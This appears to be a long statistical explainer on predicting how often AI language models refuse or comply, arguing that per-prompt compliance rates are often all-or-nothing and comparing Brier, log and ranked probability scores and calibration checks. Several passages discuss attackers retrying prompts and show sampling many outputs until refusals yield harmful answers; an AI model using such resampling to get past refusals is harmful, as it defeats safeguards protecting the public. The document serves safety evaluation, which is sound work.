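# Distributional fit and mean accuracy in models that predict all-or-nothing AI behaviour

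## What is being predicted, and why an average can mislead

Developers train AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to turn down some requests, including those for help with a fraud or a weapon. Researchers call it *refusal* when a model declines a request and *compliance* when it does what the request asks. People who plan to release or rely on a model want to know how often it will refuse or comply, so they try to forecast its behaviour. The AI whose behaviour they forecast is the *target model*. The *predictor*, which makes the forecast, can be a statistical model, a person, or another AI.

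A language model writes by drawing one fragment of text after another at random, using probabilities it computes as it goes, so it can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. For many requests, though, it refuses nearly every time or complies nearly every time. This all-or-nothing behaviour is a problem for the usual way of grading forecasts, *mean accuracy*, which measures how far the single number a predictor gives for each case falls from the outcome on average. Two predictors can tie on mean accuracy and still disagree about how often the target model refuses ten times out of ten. *Distributional fit* distinguishes them by measuring how well the probabilities they give to all the possible outcomes match the outcomes that occur.

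### From a prompt to a count

A refusal evaluation starts with a fixed list of prompts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps. The evaluator sends one prompt to the model n times. A judge (a person, a list of stock refusal phrases, or another language model) labels each response 1 if it shows the behaviour of interest and 0 if it doesn't. The labels add up to a count, r out of n. The fraction r/n estimates the probability that a single response to this prompt is labelled 1, which can't be observed directly. When the behaviour of interest is compliance, this probability is the prompt's *compliance rate*, θ.

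If every response is a separate draw with the same θ, the count follows a binomial distribution, in which the chance of exactly r compliances is θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ times the number of orders in which r compliances can fall among n responses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) counts safety failures this way but treats independence as an approximation. Shared state or temporary conditions in the service that runs the model could make its responses resemble one another, and error bars that assume independence would then be too narrow. Even when responses are independent, the error bars are wide if n is small. Ten refusals in ten responses don't establish a compliance rate of zero, since a prompt with a 3% rate produces ten straight refusals about 74% of the time.

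The judge's step involves choices that affect the measured refusal rate. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each. A panel of AI judges placed every response on a five-step scale: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal, non-responsive. These five categories then have to be reduced to two. Counting only direct and indirect refusals gives a refusal rate of 30.2%, while also counting partial compliance and non-responses gives 47.3% for the same responses.

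Judges also differ from each other. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, collected 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from four small open models, and labelled them refuse, partial or comply. For two of the models, two AI judges graded the same 35,005 responses. They agreed on 89.1% of them, but Larsen's counts work out to a compliance rate of 5.6% under one judge and 8.3% under the other. If partial answers count as compliance, the rates become 13.0% and 19.6%. One judge also gave mixed labels to identical texts, on nine of the 154 prompts to which a model had returned the same text five times. As Kher and colleagues note, a rate that comes from a judge with some randomness describes the whole evaluation pipeline rather than the target model alone.

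Compliance rates also depend on the settings. Larsen's 20 responses per prompt comprise five runs at each of four levels of *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the model's responses are. The resulting rate is an average over those levels and may not hold at any one of them. When Weidener and colleagues tried other wordings of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) on five models, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the rest. A prompt therefore has a compliance rate only for a particular model, set-up and judge.

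### One response, one prompt, a whole set

"How often will the model refuse?" can mean several things. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) distinguish these meanings for AI agents that succeed or fail at tasks, and the same distinctions apply to refusal.

A predictor may forecast a single response, which is scored 0 or 1, so one probability is a complete forecast. It may instead forecast the compliance rate of one prompt, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and this forecast can be more or less certain. Or it may forecast how compliance rates are distributed over a set of prompts, such as the shares below 5%, above 95% and in between.

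Milletarì and Kundu give a small example of how much an average over the set leaves out. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 35%, but no task has that rate. They also point out that the spread in success rates describes differences between tasks, not doubt about any one task, whose rate is fixed, even if unknown. However, if a predictor can't tell the tasks apart, the next task could be of either kind, so the spread over the set becomes the predictor's uncertainty about that task.

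A *binary* outcome is different from a *bimodal* set of rates. Refusal outcomes are binary by construction, because every response is labelled 0 or 1 whatever the rate behind it. Rates are bimodal when they form two peaks, here with most prompts near 0 or near 1. This pattern depends on the target model and the prompts. If a model complied with every prompt exactly half the time, each outcome would still be 0 or 1, but the rates would have a single peak at 0.5.

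With one response per prompt, every observed rate is 0 or 1, so a chart of the rates shows two peaks whatever the true rates are. Kher and colleagues observe that you can't tell from a single response whether a prompt's true rate is 0.6 or 0.99. When they modelled refusals, they started from a weak assumption that the rates would cluster near 0 and 1 (a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior). Experiments that sample each prompt repeatedly support this assumption for many kinds of request, but not all.

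### Three predictors with the same average

In a hypothetical example, a target model gives ten responses to each prompt in a large set and complies 30% of the time overall. The prompts fall into two groups. The model complies 3% of the time with the first group, which makes up 70% of the set, and 93% of the time with the second, so the overall rate is 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.93 = 0.30.

The *uniform predictor* gives every prompt a 30% rate. The *two-group predictor* has the correct rate and size for each group, but no information about which group each prompt is in. The *informed predictor* also has each prompt's group.

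All three predictors give the same expected total, 3,000 compliant responses from 1,000 prompts. The uniform and two-group predictors also give the same expected count for every prompt, 3 compliances in 10 (10 × 0.3 for the uniform predictor and 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 9.3 for the two-group predictor). Any measure of mean accuracy that uses these expected counts therefore gives them the same score. Both miss the true count by about 3.8 responses per prompt on average. The informed predictor, which forecasts 0.3 for prompts in the low group and 9.3 for those in the high group, misses by about 0.5.

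Their probabilities for the ten responses to one prompt look like this:

| Outcome | Uniform | Two-group | Informed, low-group prompt | Informed, high-group prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected compliances | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 9.3 |
| None in ten | 0.028 | 0.516 | 0.737 | practically 0 |
| Exactly three | 0.267 | 0.002 | 0.003 | practically 0 |
| Ten in ten | 0.000006 | 0.145 | practically 0 | 0.484 |
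| At least one | 0.972 | 0.484 | 0.263 | practically 1 |

The uniform predictor gives ten straight refusals a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. The two-group predictor averages the probabilities for the two groups, weighted by group size, which gives 0.7 × 0.97¹⁰ + 0.3 × 0.07¹⁰, or 0.516. The gap is far wider for ten compliances in ten, which have a probability of about 1 in 170,000 under the uniform predictor and about 1 in 7 under the two-group predictor. Both predictors have a point forecast of three compliances, yet the two-group predictor gives exactly three a probability of 0.002, so a point forecast can be the right average and still be a value that almost never occurs.

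The two-group predictor and the informed one show the reverse pattern. Over the whole set they forecast the same spread of counts, with about 516 prompts in 1,000 at zero and about 145 at ten, and they differ only in their forecasts for individual prompts. A predictor can therefore have an excellent distributional fit over a set without being able to identify which prompts the target model will refuse.

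The uniform predictor gets the source of the variance wrong. A single response to a randomly chosen prompt has variance 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in both pictures. In the true picture, 0.17 of that comes from differences between prompts and only 0.04 from chance within a prompt. Under the uniform predictor, all 0.21 comes from chance within a prompt. Real benchmarks show similar contrasts. *New Report*, an announcement from NIST, the US standards institute, describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent on each question about small tables than on each question about logical fallacies, but their results varied more from one table question to the next.

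One response to a prompt can't distinguish the uniform predictor from the two-group predictor, because the total is the same 0.21. Both give a 30% chance of compliance, and no scoring rule (a formula that grades stated probabilities against what happened) can rank identical forecasts. A second response to the same prompt can help distinguish them, because the uniform predictor gives a 42% chance that the two responses differ and the two-group predictor gives 8%. The two-group predictor's forecast for the second response also depends on the first, rising from 0.30 to 0.87 after a compliance and falling to 0.06 after a refusal, while the uniform predictor's forecast stays at 0.30.

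### When the average is enough

The uniform predictor is good enough for some purposes. The expected total of compliant responses depends only on the average rate, however unevenly the rates are spread, because expected counts add up. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this kind of sum in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to show why rare failures matter. If a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, it will produce one harmful output a day on average. Someone deciding how many human reviewers to hire for flagged responses may need little more than the expected total.

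The average does have to be over the right prompts. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the report behind the NIST announcement, distinguish performance on the questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalising to that population requires the spread between prompts, if only to put an error bar on the average. In the invented case, with 100 prompts and ten responses each, treating all 1,000 responses as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, but allowing for the differences between prompts gives 4.2. Milletarì and Kundu find a similar gap in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, where the correct standard error is 2.9 times the naive one.

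Other questions are about prompts rather than responses, and the average can't answer them correctly. If users can try each prompt ten times, the uniform predictor expects 972 in 1,000 prompts to get at least one compliant answer, but the true number is 484. It expects practically no prompts to work for an attacker every time, but 145 do. If the uniform predictor were right, it would be worth asking again after a single refusal, but in fact it mostly isn't.

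An average also cannot show how a model behaves on the worst prompt in a set. For a public collection of 100 harmful requests, Kher and colleagues estimated a 0.9 probability that GPT-4o mini refuses at least one of them less than 2% of the time.

Comparisons between models can also change when more outputs are sampled. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several open models. When the researchers took only each model's most likely output, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The two sets of figures aren't perfectly comparable, because taking the most likely output is a different setting from random sampling, but a buyer who saw only the 1.6% figures would have called the two models equally safe.

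Outside refusal, *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on auditing tasks, gives a cleaner example of two models with the same average. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both succeed on 29% of attempts, but GLM-5.2 succeeds in all eight of its runs on 16% of the tasks, and Kimi K3 on 0%. Both models' success rates also vary between tasks. If every task had a 29% success rate, two successes in a row would happen 8% of the time, but the actual figures are 21% for GLM-5.2 and 17% for Kimi K3. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for 19 models on tasks that chain together calls to other software. The models are within seven percentage points of each other on the share of tasks they complete at least once in five runs, but up to 44 points apart on the share they complete all five times. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) explains that measures like these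 equal the average success rate for a single attempt, but depend on the whole distribution of success rates for two or more.

Evaluators often discard that distribution without meaning to. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, averages the scores from repeated runs of a prompt by default, according to the institute's *Scoring Metrics*. Users can instead choose the most common label, the probability of at least one success, or the probability that all runs succeed. They can also keep every score. A test of distributional fit needs every score, or at least the number of successes for each prompt.

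## Mathematical results: what different scores reward

People who build predictors adjust them to get good scores, so the choice of scoring rule affects their forecasts. Conventions vary on whether high or low scores are good, but below, lower is always better. The true probability is the best forecast under some rules, but usually not under mean absolute error, one of the most common measures of mean accuracy.

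### Proper scoring rules

Suppose the target model complies with a prompt at rate q, and the predictor states a probability p. A scoring rule is *proper* if no p has a better expected score than p = q, and *strictly proper* if every other p has a worse expected score. The same definitions apply to forecasts over many outcomes, with distributions in place of p and q. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier (1950) was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit, and McCarthy (1956) first stated the general idea clearly.

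Brier's rule is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses. Compliance happens with probability q and gives a score of (1 − p)². Refusal happens with probability 1 − q and gives p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) comes from the target model's own randomness, and the predictor can't change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If the true rate is 30%, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 0.5 has 0.25, and a forecast of 0 has 0.30. For a predictor that can't tell some prompts apart, q is the average rate over those prompts. (Averaged over many forecasts, the Brier score also splits into parts for calibration and resolution.)

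### What absolute and squared error reward

Absolute error is |p − y|. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + (1 − 2q)p. This is linear in p, so the best forecast is 0 when q is below one half and 1 when q is above it. If 30% of responses comply, always forecasting 0 gives a mean absolute error of 0.30, while always forecasting the correct rate of 0.30 gives 0.42.

This flaw is especially awkward when the behaviour is mostly all or nothing. A predictor trained to minimise absolute error on single responses will give forecasts close to 0 and 1, whatever the true rates are. The forecasts will look bimodal even if the target model complies with every prompt 30% of the time.

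Scoring counts instead of single responses doesn't fix the problem. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that the best point forecast is the median of the outcomes under absolute error and the mean under squared error. In the running example, where the target model answers each prompt ten times, 52% of prompts get no compliant answers, so the median count is zero. Forecasting zero for every prompt misses by 3.0 responses on average, while forecasting three, the true mean, misses by 3.8. A predictor that expects no compliance therefore scores better on absolute error, even though 1,000 prompts will produce 3,000 compliant answers.

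Squared error rewards forecasting the mean, which gets the total right. Here the mean is three, and a forecast of three has an expected squared error of 17.4, compared with 26.4 for a forecast of zero. But a count of exactly three almost never occurs. Squared error also depends only on the mean of a predictive distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel use it as an example of a score that is proper but not strictly proper, because no forecast has a lower expected error than the true distribution, but a wrong distribution with the right mean has the same expected error. The same is true of root mean squared error and R squared, which are calculated from the same squared errors.

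### Two scores for whole distributions

The *log score* is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better. The score is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, 2.30 if it was 0.1, 4.61 if it was 0.01, and infinite if it was zero. If the true probabilities are q(k), forecasting p(k) instead raises the expected score by Σ q(k) ln[q(k)/p(k)]. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is positive unless the two distributions match, so the log score is strictly proper.

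The *ranked probability score* works with cumulative probabilities. Let F(k) be the forecast probability of k or fewer compliances in n responses, and let H(k) be 1 if the observed count was k or fewer and 0 if it was higher. The score is

[F(0) − H(0)]² + [F(1) − H(1)]² + … + [F(n − 1) − H(n − 1)]².

Each term is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question: was the count zero, was it one or less, and so on. Reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score on each question, and therefore on the sum. For outcomes on a continuous scale, such as a compliance rate, an integral replaces the sum, and the result is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). With only one response per prompt, the sum has a single term and the ranked score is the Brier score, as Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*.

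If a predictor puts all its probability on one count, its ranked score is the absolute error, the distance between that count and the observed one. Waghmare and Ziegel give an equivalent formula that makes it clearer why the ranked score doesn't share absolute error's flaw. If X and X′ are two counts drawn independently from the forecast, the ranked score is the average distance from X to the outcome minus half the average distance from X to X′. Without the subtraction, the best forecast would put all its probability on the median. The subtraction gives a predictor enough credit for spreading its probability to make the true distribution the best forecast.

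### The single-response limit

With one response per prompt, the uniform and two-group predictors make identical forecasts, so they do equally well on any score. The same is true of any two predictors with the same average.

Suppose a predictor assigns probabilities to several possible values of a prompt's compliance rate θ. Its probability that a single response complies is the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities. Call this average m. The probability of refusal is 1 − m, so m determines the whole predictive distribution for one response. A scoring rule uses only the forecast and the outcome, so two predictors with the same m get the same score as each other, whether the model complies or refuses.

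The uniform and two-group predictors both have m = 0.3, so both get a Brier score of 0.09 after a refusal and 0.49 after a compliance, and log scores of 0.36 and 1.20 respectively. They would stay tied even on a million prompts with one response each, provided that each predictor treats the prompts as independent draws. For the same reason, nobody can estimate from such data how widely rates vary in a beta-binomial model, which draws each prompt's rate from a beta distribution.

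Single responses can still show whether a predictor distinguishes between prompts. The informed predictor forecasts 0.03 for some prompts and 0.93 for others. Its average Brier score is 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the other two predictors.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the limit with a coin. One forecaster believes that each toss independently has a two-thirds chance of heads. Another believes that the coin either always lands heads, with probability two thirds, or always lands tails, with probability one third. Both give the next toss a one-third chance of tails, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

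Two responses per prompt are enough to break the tie in the running example:

| Two responses | Uniform | Two-group |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| One of each | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Both comply | 0.09 | 0.26 |

If the two-group picture is true, the two-group predictor's log score is better by an average of 0.34 per prompt with two responses, and by 3.79 with ten. More responses per prompt also let an evaluator learn more about the distribution of rates. The chance of k compliances in n responses is the average of a polynomial of degree n in θ, so it depends only on the first n moments of that distribution (the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ). With two responses per prompt, an evaluator can learn only the mean and variance of the rates, so two distributions that share these get the same score even if their shapes differ.

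The problem also occurs in practice. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) compares methods for making neural networks express uncertainty. After tuning, most of the methods did not do significantly better than a single ordinary network when the researchers scored one prediction at a time, but clear differences appeared when they scored ten predictions jointly.

Wen and colleagues also bound the loss from relying on an imperfect forecast. Suppose a decision has a payoff between 0 and 1 that depends on n outcomes. Someone who chooses by an imperfect forecast of those outcomes loses at most √(2D) in expected payoff, where D is the average gap in log score between that forecast and the best one possible from the same information. For a single response to one prompt, D is zero between the uniform and two-group predictors, so the uniform predictor is as good a guide to the decision as the two-group predictor.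 With two responses the bound is 0.82. With ten it is above 1, so it guarantees nothing, because the loss can never exceed 1.

They give a simple example in which the loss occurs. A service recommends two films and wants the viewer to like at least one, but it doesn't know which of two types of viewer it has. If it picks the two films with the highest individual chances of being liked, 62% each, there is more than a 10% chance that the viewer likes neither. Two other films have only a 50% chance each, but each type of viewer is almost certain to like one of them. A red-teamer (someone who tests a model by attacking it) faces a similar choice when picking a few prompts in the hope that at least one will work.

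### Scoring the running example

With ten responses per prompt, the uniform and two-group predictors get very different scores. The last row gives the average over all counts, weighted by how often each count occurs when the two-group assumption holds.

| Compliances in ten | Log score, uniform | Log score, two-group | Ranked score, uniform | Ranked score, two-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.57 | 0.66 | 2.20 | 0.96 |
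| Three | 1.32 | 6.30 | 0.32 | 1.74 |
| Ten | 12.04 | 1.93 | 6.20 | 4.96 |
| Average | 5.21 | 1.42 | 3.00 | 2.04 |

Each log score is the negative natural log of the probability a predictor gives to a count. The uniform predictor gives ten refusals a probability of 0.028, for a score of 3.57. The two-group predictor gives them a probability of 0.516, for a score of 0.66.

If all ten responses are refusals, H(k) is 1 in every term of the ranked score, so each term is the square of the forecast probability that the count would be higher than k. For the uniform predictor, these probabilities are 0.972, 0.851, 0.617, 0.350 and 0.150, followed by very small values, and their squares add up to 2.20. For the two-group predictor, they start at 0.484 and then stay close to 0.30 through the middle counts, because this predictor gives those counts almost no probability. Each middle term adds about 0.09,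 and the total is 0.96.

The uniform predictor does much better when the count is three. It gets the better log score for every count from two to seven, but the model produces these counts for only 3% of prompts.

The informed predictor averages 0.81 on the log score and 0.28 on the ranked score, so both rules put the three predictors in the same order, but the sizes of the improvements differ greatly. On the log score, moving from the uniform predictor to the two-group predictor gains 3.79, and learning which group each prompt belongs to gains only another 0.61. On the ranked score, the second improvement is larger, at 1.76 compared with 0.96 for the first.

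The log score behaves this way because the two-group predictor already gives each group its correct share. Learning that a prompt is in the low group can therefore multiply the probability of the outcome by at most 1/0.7, and learning that it is in the high group by at most 1/0.3. The ranked score penalizes this hedge heavily, since 30% of the forecast always sits about nine counts away from a low-group outcome. The log score therefore shows more clearly whether a predictor has the right shape, while the ranked score is better for seeing whether it picks out the right prompts.

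### Near misses and impossible events

The two rules can also favour different predictors. One example is a *certain predictor*, which knows each prompt's group and always forecasts exactly zero compliances for the low group and exactly ten for the high group. Its forecasts are usually right or nearly right, and its average ranked score is 0.42, far better than the two-group predictor's 2.04. But its log score is infinite, because about a third of prompts produce a count to which it gave zero probability.

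This difference arises because the log score is *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel show that it is essentially the only smooth proper score with this property. The ranked score depends on the whole forecast and gives better scores to forecasts closer to the outcome. If the model complies ten times out of ten, a predictor that put all its probability on nine gets a ranked score of 1, and one that put it all on zero gets 10. Both get an infinite log score.

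Statisticians have argued for decades about whether a score should take distance into account. One well-known dispute is about football, where a draw lies between a home win and an away win. Constantinou and Fenton argued for the ranked score in 2012, using pairs of made-up forecasts. In one pair, both forecasts give the home team a 60% chance, but one puts 25% on a draw and 15% on an away win, and the other swaps those two figures. When the home team wins, the log score rates the two equally, but Constantinou and Fenton preferred the first because more of its probability was close to the result. Bosse and colleagues make a similar case for taking distance into account when forecasts guide decisions, because a forecast with a lot of probability far from the truth is usually less useful.

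Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that one result can't show which forecast was better. If the home team's true chance is 90%, a forecast of 90% is better than a forecast of 100%, even if the home team wins. Scores should therefore be compared on how well they identify the better forecaster over many matches. In two simulation experiments, one using Constantinou and Fenton's examples and the other using probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds, the log score identified perfect forecasts sooner than the ranked score or the Brier score did.

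*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) shows that any given forecast gets its best ranked score (CRPS) when the outcome lands on the forecast's median, even if the forecast gives that value almost no probability. This is a more specific objection to using the score for bimodal behaviour, because the median of a forecast with two peaks can fall in the gap between them.

The ranked score can be worse for a likely outcome than for a very unlikely one. Suppose half the prompts have a 3% compliance rate and half have 97%, and a predictor has this distribution exactly right. It gives a probability of about 1 in 190,000 to five compliances in ten responses, and a 37% probability to none. Yet its ranked score is 2.24 if the count is five and 2.54, which is worse, if the count is zero. The log scores are 12.2 and 1.0 respectively, the order most people would expect. The ranked score is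 still proper, so the true distribution has the best average over many prompts, but the score for any one prompt is a poor measure of how surprising the result was.

All-or-nothing behaviour also weakens the general argument for taking distance into account. Bosse and colleagues note that the log score indirectly reflects distance if values near the observed one are also likely. This condition holds for many quantities, such as a hospital's patient numbers, but not for a target model that complies zero times or ten times and hardly ever five.

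Whether a score should give credit for near misses depends on the forecast's purpose. If the goal is to forecast the total number of compliant answers, predicting nine when the count is ten does little harm. A developer who wants to know whether a dangerous request ever gets through cares most about the difference between zero and one, but the ranked score weights that step the same as the step from five to six. Du recommends always including the log score in an evaluation, which seems right for questions about the two ends of the range.

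In practice, though, one bad outcome can dominate the average log score. The judges that label responses make mistakes, and a single wrong label can turn ten refusals into nine. If the predictor had given nine refusals zero probability, its log score becomes infinite, while its ranked score goes up by 1. The ranked score is therefore a useful check on whether a predictor lost because of a few extreme cases or because it was wrong in general.

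Programmers often avoid infinite scores by setting a floor, so that any probability below, say, 0.001 counts as 0.001. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AlphaBet* that the log score is then no longer exactly proper. In the running example, the two-group predictor assigns probabilities below 0.001 to four, five and six compliances. If it instead assigned them zero and moved the probability elsewhere, its score would be the same when those counts occurred and slightly better otherwise. The gain is tiny here, but it rewards a dishonest forecast, and it can grow when there are many rare outcomes.

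### Imperfect predictors and selected outcomes

A strictly proper score guarantees that the true distribution has the best expected score, but two such scores can rank a pair of wrong distributions differently. Du gives an example in which the outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One forecast is a bell curve that is too wide by some factor, and the other is too narrow by the same factor. The wide forecast gets the better log score, the narrow one gets the better CRPS, and the two tie on the spherical score, which is also proper. Waghmare and Ziegel add that such disagreements can persist with unlimited data, so collecting more responses may never resolve them.

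The scale of measurement can also affect which forecast scores better. Du shows that one forecast of wind speed can have a better CRPS than another, but a worse one when both are converted into wind power, which depends on the cube of the speed. The difference in log score between two forecasts stays the same under any smooth conversion. This matters for compliance rates because statisticians often convert rates to log-odds, which stretches out the values near 0 and 1. The CRPS ranking may therefore depend on whether they score the forecasts as rates or as log-odds.

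Even a proper score will mislead if evaluators choose the cases by their outcomes. Suppose that after an incident they score predictors only on the prompts with which the model complied every time, which make up 14.5% of prompts in the running example. A predictor that forecasts ten compliances for every prompt would look perfect on them.

Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and demonstrate it in a simulation. One forecaster used all the available information, and another added a large constant error to the same forecasts. Over all 10,000 cases, their mean absolute errors were 0.64 and 2.51 respectively. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 1.35 and 1.16, so the biased forecaster scored better. Evaluators can avoid the problem by grouping cases by forecast instead of outcome. To emphasise extreme outcomes, they can also use weighted versions of the proper scores,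 which keep every case and remain proper.

### Scores as training rewards

Developers also use scoring rules as rewards when they train language models to forecast. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, gets a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the ones with high rewards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes the standard reward for training reasoning models, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This reward does not depend on any confidence the model states. A predictor trained this way would learn to predict that the target model will refuse, whether the chance of compliance was 3% or 40%. A proper score on the stated probability would reward it for distinguishing these cases.

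All strictly proper scores have the same ideal forecast. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of score still matters in training, using yes-or-no questions about news events. The researchers trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B five times, changing only the reward. The rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two scores from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight near 0.5. The researchers then collected five forecasts from each trained model on each of 965 new questions.

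| Reward in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Ranking (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Calibration error is the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. The ranking column shows the chance that an event that happened was given a higher forecast probability than one that didn't.

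The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and ranking, and the model trained on the log score had the best log score and calibration. But the differences between these two models were small, and each model came from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated both conditions three times, the log-trained models still had the better log score and calibration, and they also had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662). The two sets of models tied on ranking. So the experiment doesn't show that training on a score is the best way to do well on it.

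The kinds of error still differed in the repeated runs. The researchers estimated that the Brier-trained forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained forecasts had less bias and less random noise. The weak result for Beta(8,8) is also relevant to forecasting refusals, because a rule that concentrates on errors near 0.5 gives little incentive for accuracy near 0 and 1, where most compliance rates lie when behaviour is all-or-nothing. This result too came from a single run, on news questions, so it is only a hint.

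The training method can also undo the effect of a proper score. A common algorithm, GRPO, takes the rewards of several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the average is harmless but that dividing by the standard deviation can change the probability the model learns to state. In the limit of large groups, training acts as if each outcome's true probability were divided by the standard deviation of the rewards for that outcome, and the results were then rescaled to add up to one.

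For example, suppose the true compliance rate is 0.30, the reward is the Brier score, and the forecasts cluster tightly around 0.30. A small change in the forecast changes the reward in proportion to 0.7 if the model complies and 0.3 if it refuses, so rewards vary more after a compliance. Dividing each outcome's probability by the relative spread of its rewards gives 0.3/0.7 for compliance and 0.7/0.3 for refusal. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives an effective target of about 0.16 for compliance. As the forecasts move down toward that target, the imbalance grows and the target falls further. The forecasts therefore drift toward 0, which is also the forecast that absolute error rewards. Ye and colleagues point out that other patterns of reward can flatten forecasts instead.

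Turtel and colleagues left out the division for this reason. Ye and colleagues tested its effect on the language model GLM-4.5-Air, which they trained to search for news and forecast events. Dividing by the standard deviation made the model's proper scores worse, but the model picked the right outcome about as often as it did without the division.

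## Calibration checks for outcomes that pile up at zero and one

A proper score sums up a predictor's performance in one number but doesn't show what kind of mistakes the predictor makes. Calibration checks test for one kind, a mismatch between predicted probabilities and how often the outcomes occur. If a predictor is calibrated, about 80% of the responses it gives an 80% chance of compliance will comply.

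### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A *reliability diagram* plots observed frequencies against forecast probabilities. A calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. With one response per prompt, the uniform predictor in the running example has a single point because it always forecasts 0.30, and that point is on the diagonal because the target model complies 30% of the time. The informed predictor has two points, at 0.03 and 0.93, which are also on the diagonal, so both predictors are perfectly calibrated.

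Many predictors rarely state the same probability twice, so evaluators sort their forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of its responses that comply. *Combining Priors with Experience* (2024) describes *expected calibration error* (ECE) as the average gap between forecast and frequency across the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the forecasts.

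A low ECE is easy to achieve. The uniform predictor has an ECE of zero even though it treats all prompts alike. The certain predictor, which forecasts 0 for every low-group prompt and 1 for every high-group prompt, has an ECE of 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.042, although it is much better at finding the prompts the model will refuse. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that assigns every picture a 50% chance of being a dog when half the pictures are dogs and half are cats. This classifier is calibrated but not very useful.

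### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score does penalise a predictor that can't tell cases apart, and a formula that Murphy published in 1973 shows by how much. Group the responses by forecast. Let p be the forecast in a group, q the group's compliance frequency, w its share of all responses, and ȳ the overall compliance frequency. Each group has an average Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), so the score for the whole set is

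Σ w(p − q)² + Σ w q(1 − q).

The second sum is the variance within groups, which equals the total variance minus the variance between groups. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) goes through the algebra, which ends with

Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The three terms are *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty*. Despite its name, reliability is a penalty, and it is zero for a calibrated predictor. Resolution lowers the score, and it is higher when the frequencies differ more between groups. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes.

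| Predictor, single responses | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (always 0.30) | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Informed | 0 | 0.170 | 0.210 | 0.040 |
| Certain | 0.002 | 0.170 | 0.210 | 0.042 |
| Informed, but with the groups swapped | 0.810 | 0.170 | 0.210 | 0.850 |

The uniform and informed predictors are both perfectly calibrated, so the 0.170 difference between their scores is entirely due to resolution. That difference equals the variance between prompts in this example, which is the most resolution any predictor can have. The informed predictor's 0.040 is therefore the best possible expected Brier score on single responses.

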